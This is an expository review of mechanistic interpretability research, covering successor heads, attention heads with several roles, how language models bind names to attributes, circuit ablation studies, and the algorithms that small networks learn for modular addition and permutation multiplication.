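In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that move an item one step along a sequence, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday" or from "1" to "2". They tested eight kinds of sequence, including numerals, number words, days, months and letters. They calculated from the weights how attending to a single token would change every logit, as McDougall and colleagues did for copy suppression.

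A head passes the test for "Monday" if it raises "Tuesday" more than any other day. A *successor head* passes for more than half of the tokens tested. Gould and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

One head can do this for many sequences if the model represents their items in a common form. The proposal is that the vector for item i of sequence s is approximately a sum,

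x ≈ vᵢ + vₛ

where vᵢ encodes the position and vₛ the sequence. "February" is then roughly "second" plus "month". The OV circuit is linear, so it can act on each part separately. It could turn "second" into a boost for everything that comes third, and "month" into a boost for every month, and "March" would receive both.

To test this, the researchers trained two projections on Pythia-1.4B to separate a token's position from its sequence, then combined the position of one token with the sequence of another. On pairs held out from training, the combined vector always decoded to the right token. The method also worked for most Roman numerals, which were not in the training data. For example, combining the position of "VI" with the sequence of "January" gave "June". It failed for I, V and X, which the model seems to treat as letters. V came out as 22, its place in the alphabet.

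Part of the position code represents the last digit. Gould and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector into a few active components called *features*, and found features shared by numbers with the same last digit. A classifier trained to read the last digit from numerals also correctly classified 94 of 102 tokens from other sequences. When the researchers subtracted the "5" feature from "fifth" and added the "7" feature, the successor head promoted "eighth".

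The shared code doesn't fully explain the head. When such edits moved an item forwards, they worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months, but failed for days and letters. Some combined vectors that decoded correctly still gave the wrong successor after passing through the head. The last-digit features also don't explain why the head favours later items in general.

*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) found that head 9.1 of GPT-2 gives the right successor for 90.63% of number words. Given a month, however, the head promotes the next rank instead of the next month, so it seems to use the month's position in the sequence but not the fact that the sequence is months.

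### One head, several jobs

The successor head in Pythia-1.4B also completes acronyms, copies earlier words and promotes items further along a sequence than the next one. On ordinary text, advancing a sequence accounted for only 38% of the head's reduction in loss.

Such mixtures seem to be normal. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) examined the ten features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. The estimate depends on human judgement of what counts as unrelated, but it would have to be far too high for most heads to have only one role.

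Two tasks can therefore share a head but use it in different roles. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared heads across tasks and across two ways of prompting for the same task. On average, 73% of the heads it identified for a task were the same under both kinds of prompt, and these heads produced the same outputs under both. When different tasks shared a head, its outputs often differed between tasks.

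*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) re-examined heads that make a model follow the information in its prompt, which earlier work had tied to particular relations. Searches on different relations found different sets of heads, but these sets repeatedly included a common core that also worked for other relations.

*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that a head can change what it responds to. Each prompt listed three facts about which points in a small network were linked, then asked about one of them. Mohapatra and Bassett edited the model's internal state in an early layer, much as one inserts a task vector, to make it answer about Fact 2 when the prompt asked about Fact 1. They also made the reverse edit. Across both directions, the answer switched on all 512 prompts where the two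 facts called for different answers.

They followed two later heads in each model. The edit raised the share of the heads' response that came from Fact 2 by 79 and 97 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B, and by 69 and 92 points in Qwen3-14B. The prompt and weights stayed the same. In both cases the heads can be described as responding to whichever fact the model is looking up, but this description predicts their behaviour only if one also knows the task.

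The effect of one head on another also differed between the tasks. In Gemma, predicting the later head's response from measurements on the same task gave 53.6% less error than using an average over both tasks. In Qwen, it gave only 5.0% less. Neither head matters much by itself, since restoring one to its original output reversed less than 2% of the change in the answer.

### Three ways to find what Tim loves

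A mechanism that looks general sometimes covers only simple cases. Given "Ann loves pie, Tim loves tea", a model has to keep track of who loves what. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes how researchers first proposed that models tag paired items with a shared label, and later that the label is the pair's place in the list. On this account, a model asked what Tim loves works out that Tim is in the second pair and retrieves the item from that pair.

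Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists and found two other mechanisms at work. They used pairs of prompts like these:

| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Pair 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Pair 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Pair 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

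They saved the model's internal state at the last token of the second prompt, just before it retrieves the answer, and patched it into the original. The new answer depends on what that state contains:

- **Positional:** it contains "pair 2", and the model answers "jam".
- **Lexical:** it contains "Ann", and the model answers "ale", Ann's drink in the original prompt.
- **Reflexive:** it contains a pointer to "pie" itself, and the model answers "pie".

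Although the model must identify the answer before it can point to it, a reflexive pointer is still useful because transformers like these process text only from left to right. If the question is "Who loves tea?", a lexical search would need the vector at "Tim" to contain "tea", but it can't because "tea" comes later in the text. The model can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at "tea" and follow it back.

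The patched state could also have contained the word "pie" as a finished answer. To rule this out, the researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", which did not appear in the original prompt. The model did not answer "cod", so the state held a pointer that had nothing to point to in the original prompt. When they patched one layer later, after retrieval, the model answered "cod".

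In lists of 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer at either end of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of answers, but many of the others came from groups near the right position, so the positional signal was still present but imprecise. The lexical and reflexive signals were more precise. Across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, the balance among the three signals depended on the answer's place in the list and within its group.

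Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three signals in a formula for the score of the item in group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; p, σₚ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the three mechanisms select. The first term is a bell curve around p, and each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The width of the curve and the weights of the lexical and reflexive terms depend on the position. The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B's average responses to patching and tested it on held-out combinations of p, l and r. A similarity of 1 means the predicted probabilities match the model's exactly. The figures below are averages over questions about the first, second and third item in a group.

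| Prediction | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, with exact position | 0.85 |
| Blurred position only | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Every item equally likely | 0.50 |
| Exact position only | 0.44 |

Predicting from exact position does worse than treating every item as equally likely because it puts all the probability on one item. Spreading the probability over nearby positions raises the score from 0.44 to 0.76 before either of the other mechanisms is added, which accounts for much of the improvement over the older account. The positional account is therefore part of a broader one, and it is nearly sufficient at the ends of a list.

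Position can also have more than one dimension. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used texts that give several facts about each person, such as a birthplace and a current home. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it found a grid that encodes the order of the people along one direction and the order of the relations along another. Moving an internal state across the grid changed the answer accordingly. The questions were worded to prevent simple matching with the text, so the models may still use lexical retrieval when the wording allows it.

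### Is the head the right unit?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the model's whole state at one token, so their three mechanisms describe what information the model uses but not which heads are involved. This may be an advantage, because the heads responsible for a task vary greatly between models.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, selected heads by where they attend and then ablated them in three models with about a billion active parameters. The changes in accuracy on the name task, in percentage points, were:

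| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| S-inhibition pattern | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name-mover pattern | +7 | −17 | −18 |

Pythia has heads that attend to the correct name as name movers do, but removing them slightly helps, so a similar attention pattern is poor evidence that heads play the same role. Accuracy alone can also miss an effect, since removing the S-inhibition heads from OLMoE left accuracy almost unchanged but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Xu's figures may not be directly comparable with earlier work, because GPT-2 Small preferred the correct name only 57% of the time in Xu's study, far less often than Wang and colleagues found.

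The number of heads a task depends on may reflect how a model's attention is built. Each head in the Pythia models has its own keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses *grouped-query attention*, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, counted how many heads had to be ablated, starting with the most important, to cause 80% of the possible damage:

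| Model | Name task | Repeated random tokens | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Cannot do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The paper gives both figures for fact recall in the smallest Qwen model. The fact-recall column uses only facts that every model in the family knows. When the test uses all the facts that Pythia-6.9B knows, the count falls from 93 to 4, so the count depends heavily on the test questions.

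Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits and could make large models easier to interpret. The difference between the two families is clear, but its cause is uncertain because they also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, as Venkatesh acknowledges. In addition, the 12 heads in each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B share two sets of keys and values, so disabling one set disrupts six heads at once. A count of one can therefore represent a larger intervention in Qwen than in Pythia.

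In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both names and facts is in the first layer. Xu found that removing *any* five heads from OLMo's first layer lowered accuracy on sequences such as days and months by 57.5 points on average, presumably because that layer prepares the input for later layers. Venkatesh's control ablations were in other layers, so they don't rule out this kind of general damage. Finding a single head that every task depends on may therefore do little to explain how the model does any of them.

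Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, raise the same objection to circuits in general, citing Merullo and colleagues' work as an example. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, then ablated each circuit and tested all the tasks. With their main method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. Even the circuits for unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions, had largely the same components.

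The objection is weaker against the colour experiment. Most of the shared components Li and Subramani found were feed-forward blocks, including 14 of the 17 common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, whereas Merullo and colleagues' 78% overlap counts only attention heads. The repair also tested how the shared heads affect one another, which an overlap figure doesn't measure.

Circuits built from smaller units are more specific to a task but vary more between examples of it. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks, ablating a task's own circuit did 29.4 points more damage than ablating another task's circuit. But in a typical case, the neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up only 3.9% of the circuit for any one example. The equivalent figure for circuits built from heads and whole blocks was 88.6%. In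 a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, circuits built from sparse-autoencoder features behaved much like those built from neurons.

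## Do networks trained on modular addition learn one algorithm or several?

Nobody knows in advance how a language model ought to work out what Tim loves, so it is hard to tell when an explanation is complete. Small networks trained on arithmetic are easier to study because researchers understand the task fully, can run every possible input, and can train hundreds of networks to compare. The standard example is *modular addition*, but even there researchers have disagreed about whether all networks learn the same algorithm.

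### The task

Modular addition gives the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number n, the *modulus*. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. The network receives a and b, each between 0 and n − 1, and produces a logit for every possible answer c. Many of the networks below use n = 59, so there are 59² = 3,481 possible questions. Such networks often memorise their training questions long before they can answer new ones. Researchers call this delay *grokking*, and they first examined these networks to explain it.

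Some moduli have a structure that a network could exploit. With modulus 6, for instance, the numbers 0 to 5 fall into three equal-sized classes, called *cosets*, according to their remainder modulo 3: {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. The cosets of a and b determine the coset of a + b, so any number from {1, 4} plus any number from {2, 5} gives 0 or 3 modulo 6. A prime modulus such as 59 has no such shortcut, because its only cosets are single numbers and the whole set.

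Modular addition became a test of the *universality hypothesis*, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar internal solutions. If this is true, an explanation of one network should also apply to others.

### Adding angles or adding points

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two algorithms. Both begin by placing the numbers around a circle:

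E_a = (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πf/n

The *frequency* f is the number of times the sequence from 0 to n − 1 winds around the circle.

The *Clock*, which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier in 2023, adds the two angles. It does this by multiplying coordinates, as in

cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

and gives each candidate c the logit

cos(w(a + b − c))

The wave cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n) equals 1 when c is the correct answer to a + b mod n. With n = 59 and f = 1, the number next to the correct answer gets 0.994, which is barely lower. With f = 17, that same number gets −0.24, so a network can separate neighbours by adding up waves of several frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found three to eight frequencies in their transformers.

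The *Pizza* averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can read off the answer from the slice that contains the midpoint. The logit for c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is a weakness because it shrinks to zero when a and b are directly opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. The Pizza's advantage is that it needs only an absolute value and no multiplication. A feed-forward layer can easily produce absolute values with *ReLU*, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

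Zhong and colleagues trained a standard one-layer transformer and a version with constant attention, which always weighted a and b equally. They used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. *Gradient symmetricity* measures how similarly small changes to the two input vectors affect the output, and it should be high for the Pizza and lower for the Clock. *Distance irrelevance* is low when the correct answer's logit depends mainly on a − b, as it should in the Pizza because of its extra factor.

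| | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

When only one circle was kept in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Accuracy also fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza algorithm predicts.

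They then mixed constant and learned attention in different proportions. As the share of learned attention rose, networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. All these networks were trained on the same task and had perfect accuracy on new questions, so the result seemed a clear counterexample to universality. If such a small change could produce a different algorithm in a one-layer network, a large language model might contain many unrelated circuits for a single task.

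But the comparison covered only part of what the networks learned. The number vectors formed clean circles in just 34% of the successful one-layer runs. In the others, they formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain most of these.

### How the ReLU layer completes the Pizza

The midpoint's direction encodes half the angle the network needs, so the feed-forward layer has to double it. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the layer does it.

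Most neurons in the layer respond mainly to one frequency. If φ is the *phase* of a neuron's input wave, meaning how far the wave is shifted, the phase of its output wave is almost exactly 2φ. Leaving aside the Pizza's extra factor, the neuron contributes

ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ)

to the logit of c. The phases of different neurons are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so the sum of their contributions approximates an integral:

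∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π

Each neuron acts as one rectangle under the curve. The layer gets the answer by adding up the rectangles, and their errors largely cancel in the sum.

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, this sum differed from the integral by 3–5%. They also used the weights alone to calculate an upper limit on the error, which was 48–70%. That limit is loose but still informative, since a limit of 100% would guarantee nothing. Of 151 networks with different random seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. For 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks, the approximation errors were below 10%. The integral therefore describes many, but not all, constant-attention networks well.

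One result did not fit. The full network's logits matched the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. Yip and colleagues traced this to a smaller wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. It contributes roughly

−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c))

For numbers on opposite sides of the circle, cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so this term raises the correct answer's logit where the Pizza fails. A network can therefore use the Pizza and still produce outputs that look like the Clock's, so output patterns don't reliably show which algorithm it uses. Zhong and colleagues had also noticed these extra waves but judged that they contributed little to the final answer.

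### The Chinese Remainder Theorem, exact and approximate

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. They based it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a large modular sum into smaller ones. Take 45 + 56 modulo 91, where 91 = 7 × 13:

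1. Modulo 7, the two numbers leave remainders of 3 and 0, so their sum leaves 3. The candidates are 3, 10, 17 and so on up to 87.
2. Modulo 13, they leave 6 and 4, so their sum leaves 10. The candidates are 10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88.
3. Only 10 is on both lists, so the answer is 10.

Each list is a coset, and the theorem guarantees that the lists share exactly one number if the factors have no common divisor.

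A neuron can represent such a coset with a wave. For n = 91 and f = 13,

cos(2π × 13x/91) = cos(2πx/7)

This has the same value for every x with the same remainder modulo 7. With a prime modulus, no frequency gives exact classes like these, but some numbers still get nearly the same value. For n = 59 and f = 17, adding 7 to x moves it two full turns around the circle plus one fifty-ninth of a turn, so numbers that are 7 apart are neighbours on this circle.

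McCracken and colleagues call a run of such neighbours an *approximate coset*:

{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}

For a prime modulus, the step d is the number for which f × d leaves a remainder of 1, and k₁ and k₂ set how far the run extends. The frequencies 17, 3 and 44 are those of the three main circles in Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network. If the correct answer is 20, its nearest neighbours are:

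| Frequency | Step d | 20 and its nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 7 | 6, 13, 20, 27, 34 |
| 3 | 20 | 39, 0, 20, 40, 1 |
| 44 | 55 | 28, 24, 20, 16, 12 |

Only 20 appears in all three rows. These short lists are a simplification. In a real network, a neuron may be active on about half the circle, and more strongly on some numbers than on others. The network adds up the contributions, and the number that scores well at every frequency gets the highest logit.

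The account assumes *simple neurons*, whose weights follow a single frequency. With shifts s and t and a positive constant α, the weights are

- cos(w(a − s)) for the first input,
- cos(w(b − t)) for the second input, and
- α cos(w(c − s − t)) for the output.

McCracken and colleagues proved that a simple neuron in the first layer is active only on an approximate coset that contains the correct answer. They then asked how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose that it picks m frequencies at random and that the logit of c is

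h(c) = Σ cos(2πf(c − a − b)/n), summed over the m frequencies

The correct answer beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, this gives five frequencies when n = 59 and nine when n = 5,900, so making the modulus a hundred times larger less than doubles the number of frequencies.

McCracken and colleagues tested this on transformers of both types and on purely feed-forward networks. The moduli spanned several orders of magnitude and included primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors. In each type of network, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve.

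### A disc in both kinds of transformer

In a follow-up by largely the same team, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, examined all the neurons with the same frequency as a group. They recorded each neuron's input before the ReLU for every pair (a, b), which gives one point per pair in a space with as many dimensions as there are neurons. For simple neurons, the input to neuron i is

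cos(wa + φᵢ) + cos(wb + ψᵢ)

where φᵢ and ψᵢ are the phases for the two numbers. Swapping a and b doesn't change the sum, so the researchers assumed that both phases follow the same distribution. They proved that the points can then take only two shapes:

- If the two phases are equal in every neuron, two coordinates describe all the points: cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). This is the Pizza's vector sum, and the points fill a *disc*.
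- Otherwise, four coordinates are necessary: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The points form a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for each number.

Adding the torus's coordinates in pairs produces the disc, so the disc is a flattened torus. The Clock's circle, which depends only on a + b, cannot occur under these assumptions.

The researchers then analysed two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as an example of the Pizza and the other of the Clock. In the frequency group they examined from each network, two components explained more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc. The disc is stronger evidence against the Clock, because two components can also describe a circle. In both networks, the neurons were also most active when a and b were close together, which was supposed to be a sign of the Pizza. A feed-forward network that received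 the two number vectors side by side formed a torus instead.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. This conclusion is best supported for the version that Zhong and colleagues described, in which attention adds the angles before the feed-forward layer. Yip and colleagues place the Clock's multiplication in the feed-forward layer, and the torus result is compatible with this. Turning a torus into a circle takes the same multiplication as the Clock, and the side-by-side networks do this after the first layer. These networks show little dependence on a − b and resemble the Clock by Zhong and colleagues' two measures.

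The two kinds of transformer also differ from each other. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared where neurons were most active across hundreds of trained networks, using a measure that is zero for identical distributions. The transformers with constant and learned attention differed by only 0.03, while each differed from the side-by-side networks by 0.17 to 0.20. On gradient symmetricity, however, the two kinds of transformer differed by 0.78. A few first-layer neurons in the learned-attention networks also contained a term that depends directly on a + b, as expected under the Clock. Attention therefore seems to do some of the Clock's multiplication, but too little to replace the disc.

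The disc result undermines the original dispute more than the approximate theorem does, because it shows that a standard example of the Clock has the Pizza's geometry where the two algorithms should differ most. Yip and colleagues' result suggests how this example could have been mistaken for a Clock, since extra waves can give a Pizza network the outputs of a Clock.

### What the unified account predicts

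The approximate theorem is a template that networks can implement with different weights. It reconciles the Clock and the Pizza in that both use several frequencies to narrow down one answer. To absorb them, it would also have to predict the observations specific to each, as well as new ones.

Its best-known prediction, that about log n frequencies suffice, does not distinguish it from the Clock. The formula for h(c) is the Clock's logit formula summed over frequencies, so the same result can be derived from the Clock. The theorem also shows only that this many frequencies are enough, not that training will produce so few. One-layer feed-forward networks that receive each number as a separate input rather than as a learned vector use all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies. Adding learned vectors or a second layer sharply reduces the number, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't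 know why.

A more distinctive result is that networks trained with n = 66 were more likely to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets, which neither the Clock nor the Pizza explains. But McCracken and colleagues also found that networks often learned only one such frequency alongside others that do not produce exact cosets, and that the neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved similarly.

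The unified account differs most clearly from the Clock in the first layer, where each neuron should add a wave in a to a wave in b. When McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted sums of this form, the networks kept 100% accuracy across a wide range of training settings. In deeper transformers, the later layers also needed terms that depend on a + b.

The broader account is less detailed. Approximate cosets can be of any length, so almost any neuron that is active on one stretch of its circle qualifies. Saying that a network uses approximate cosets therefore adds little to saying that its neurons follow waves of one frequency. Unlike the Pizza account, the template doesn't predict that a network with one circle will fail at particular values of a − b. It also doesn't explain how the ReLU layer doubles an angle, or how many neurons each frequency needs. Whether the template still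 counts as the networks' mechanism depends on the level of abstraction.

### How simple are the neurons?

Both papers by this team depend on the simple-neuron assumption, which is only approximately true. In narrower networks, many neurons have a second frequency, which McCracken and colleagues found fades as the layers get wider. Yip and colleagues found a second frequency in about 84% of neurons in 512-neuron networks, where it corrected the Pizza algorithm's weakness. Replacing neurons with simple ones can leave accuracy at 100% because the other main frequencies still pick out the right answer. It would be more informative to measure how far the correct logit still exceeds the others for numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

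The waves can also have a different shape. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained one-layer ReLU networks on addition modulo 97 and found input weights close to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value instead of rising and falling smoothly. A single cosine captures only about 81% of the variation in a perfect square wave, so the disc theorem would not hold exactly for such neurons. The coset description might fit them better than the cosine, because a square wave gives every number on half the circle the same weight.

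In these networks, the output phase still equalled the sum of the two input phases. Replacing all the weights with ideal waves, either square or smooth at the input, left accuracy above 99.9%. Swaroop also trained networks on data with 30% of the labels wrong, and these networks answered only 0.4% of new questions correctly. Replacing their weights with ideal waves of the same frequencies and phases raised this to 95.8%. A network that fails at the task can therefore still contain the main structure.

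An image-generating model departs further from the assumption. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained one to do modular addition with pictures of numbers. Terms that combine both numbers already dominated before the feed-forward layer applied its non-linear function, while terms for a single number had shrunk. This is closer to the Clock than to a disc or torus of simple neurons. The model differs too much from a one-layer transformer for the finding to overturn the disc result, but the finding counts against extending that result to every architecture.

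### Evidence from other groups

Independent work supports parts of the unified account but does not test all of it. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks with 512 neurons and n = 23. Each neuron followed a single frequency, and its output phase was twice its input phase. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they replaced ReLU in a trained network with an absolute value or a square, but fell to about 4% when they replaced it with x or x³. The network therefore relies on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, as the Pizza algorithm requires.

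Because their networks add the vectors for a and b before passing the sum to the neurons, the two phases must be equal. The result is therefore good evidence for how a disc network works, but it can't show that other networks would learn a disc.

He and colleagues also derived a prediction that the coset template doesn't make. In an idealised network with all frequencies equally represented and a square in place of ReLU, the logit of c is proportional to

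−1 + (n/2)[c = a + b] + (n/4)([c = 2a] + [c = 2b])

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo n and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 8 modulo 23, the correct answer, 11, has the highest logit, but 6 and 16 have false peaks about half as high. These errors come from the same dependence on a − b that weakens the Pizza.

The Clock is also still used as an explanation. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) describes a new result in terms of the Clock, and cites the approximate theorem as having unified the known addition algorithms but doesn't test it. The task was multiplication modulo 113. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 is 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 243, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113.

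When Nguyen sorted the numbers by exponent, only four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 neurons each followed mainly one frequency. In the usual order, no frequency stood out, which had led earlier researchers to think that multiplication required a different, less interpretable algorithm. The mechanism for addition therefore extends to multiplication, at least in about 80% of the training runs. But Nguyen's evidence for the Clock in particular is that neuron activity depends on the sum of the exponents, and a ReLU acting on a disc can also produce this dependence. Determining which algorithm the network uses would require an analysis of the neurons' inputs like the one by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues.

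None of these accounts fully explains why training finds such waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training doesn't have to find waves just because a network can solve the task with them, and that some theories assume the waves from the start. It tries instead to derive the waves from the training data and the first steps of learning. Such an explanation could also show which architectures lead to a disc and which to a torus.

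## How were two explanations of networks that multiply permutations reconciled?

A *permutation* is a rearrangement of a fixed number of objects, and multiplying two permutations means carrying out one after the other. In the product xy, y comes first. The order can change the result, unlike in modular addition, where a + b equals b + a. For example, if y swaps the objects in places 1 and 2, and x swaps those in places 2 and 3, then xy moves the object in place 1 to place 3, whereas yx moves it to place 2.

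The 120 permutations of five objects form a *group* called S₅. In a group, combining any two elements gives another element, and every element x has an inverse x⁻¹ that undoes it. The numbers in modular addition also form a group.

Two teams trained the same kind of small network to multiply in S₅ and reached incompatible explanations. The network has one layer of ReLU neurons and gives each candidate answer z the logit

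logit(z) = bias(z) + Σ uᵢ(z) × ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)]

Neuron i adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y. If the total is positive, the neuron changes the logit of each candidate z in proportion to uᵢ(z). The teams disagreed about what these numbers encode.

### Multiplying matrices

A *representation* assigns a matrix ρ(x) to every element x of a group, so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their product: ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). In modular addition, the matrices can be rotations, and each frequency gives a different representation.

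S₅ has seven *irreducible* representations, meaning ones that don't split into smaller ones. The *sign* representation assigns 1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The *standard* representation comes from using each permutation of five objects to permute the five axes of a five-dimensional space. This leaves the direction (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, and the standard representation describes the effect on the four dimensions perpendicular to it with 4 × 4 matrices.

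Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies such matrices:

1. It looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Its neurons compute the product ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy).
3. It gives each candidate z the logit trace[ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹)], where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

If z is the right answer, the matrix in step 3 is the identity, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's logit formula, so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm.

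Chughtai and colleagues found signs of the algorithm in networks trained on seven groups, although networks trained on the same group often learned different representations. They called this *weak universality*, meaning that the networks follow a common principle but one network's circuits aren't enough to predict another's.

### Ruling out candidates

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained 128 networks on S₅ and noticed that most neurons' inputs took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to cosets. For example, sorting the 120 permutations in S₅ by where they move the object in place 5 gives five cosets of 24.

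One kind of neuron checks whether xy moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The object passes through some place k on the way, and the neuron's inputs are as follows:

| Place k | Input from x, if x moves k to 1 | Input from y, if y moves 5 to k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

If y moves the object to place 2 and x moves it from there to place 1, the inputs are −2 and 2, which cancel, so the neuron is inactive. If x instead moves it from place 2 to somewhere else, the inputs don't cancel. The neuron is also inactive when the total is negative, so its inactivity doesn't show whether xy moves 5 to 1. When the neuron is active, xy does not move 5 to 1, and the neuron favours candidates that don't either. A second neuron with the signs reversed is active when the total is negative. With neurons for all 25 combinations of starting place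 and destination, the network can rule out every wrong answer.

### The same evidence, read twice

Chughtai and colleagues had four main pieces of evidence for matrix multiplication, mostly from one network. Stander and colleagues argued that cosets could account for most of this evidence, and said they couldn't reproduce the rest.

**Logits.** The traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's logits, but a network that counts shared cosets would produce the same pattern. In the standard representation, the trace in step 3 is one less than the number of objects that xy and z move to the same place. Each match corresponds to a coset that contains both xy and z, so the logits can't show whether the network multiplied matrices or counted shared cosets.

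The input weights could have varied in 120 independent directions but varied in only 17, one for the sign representation and 16 for the matrix entries of the standard representation. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence of a lookup table of matrices. Stander and colleagues also found weights concentrated on particular representations, but they found no table of matrices except for the sign representation. They attributed the concentration to cosets, because a function that is constant on cosets can involve only certain representations.

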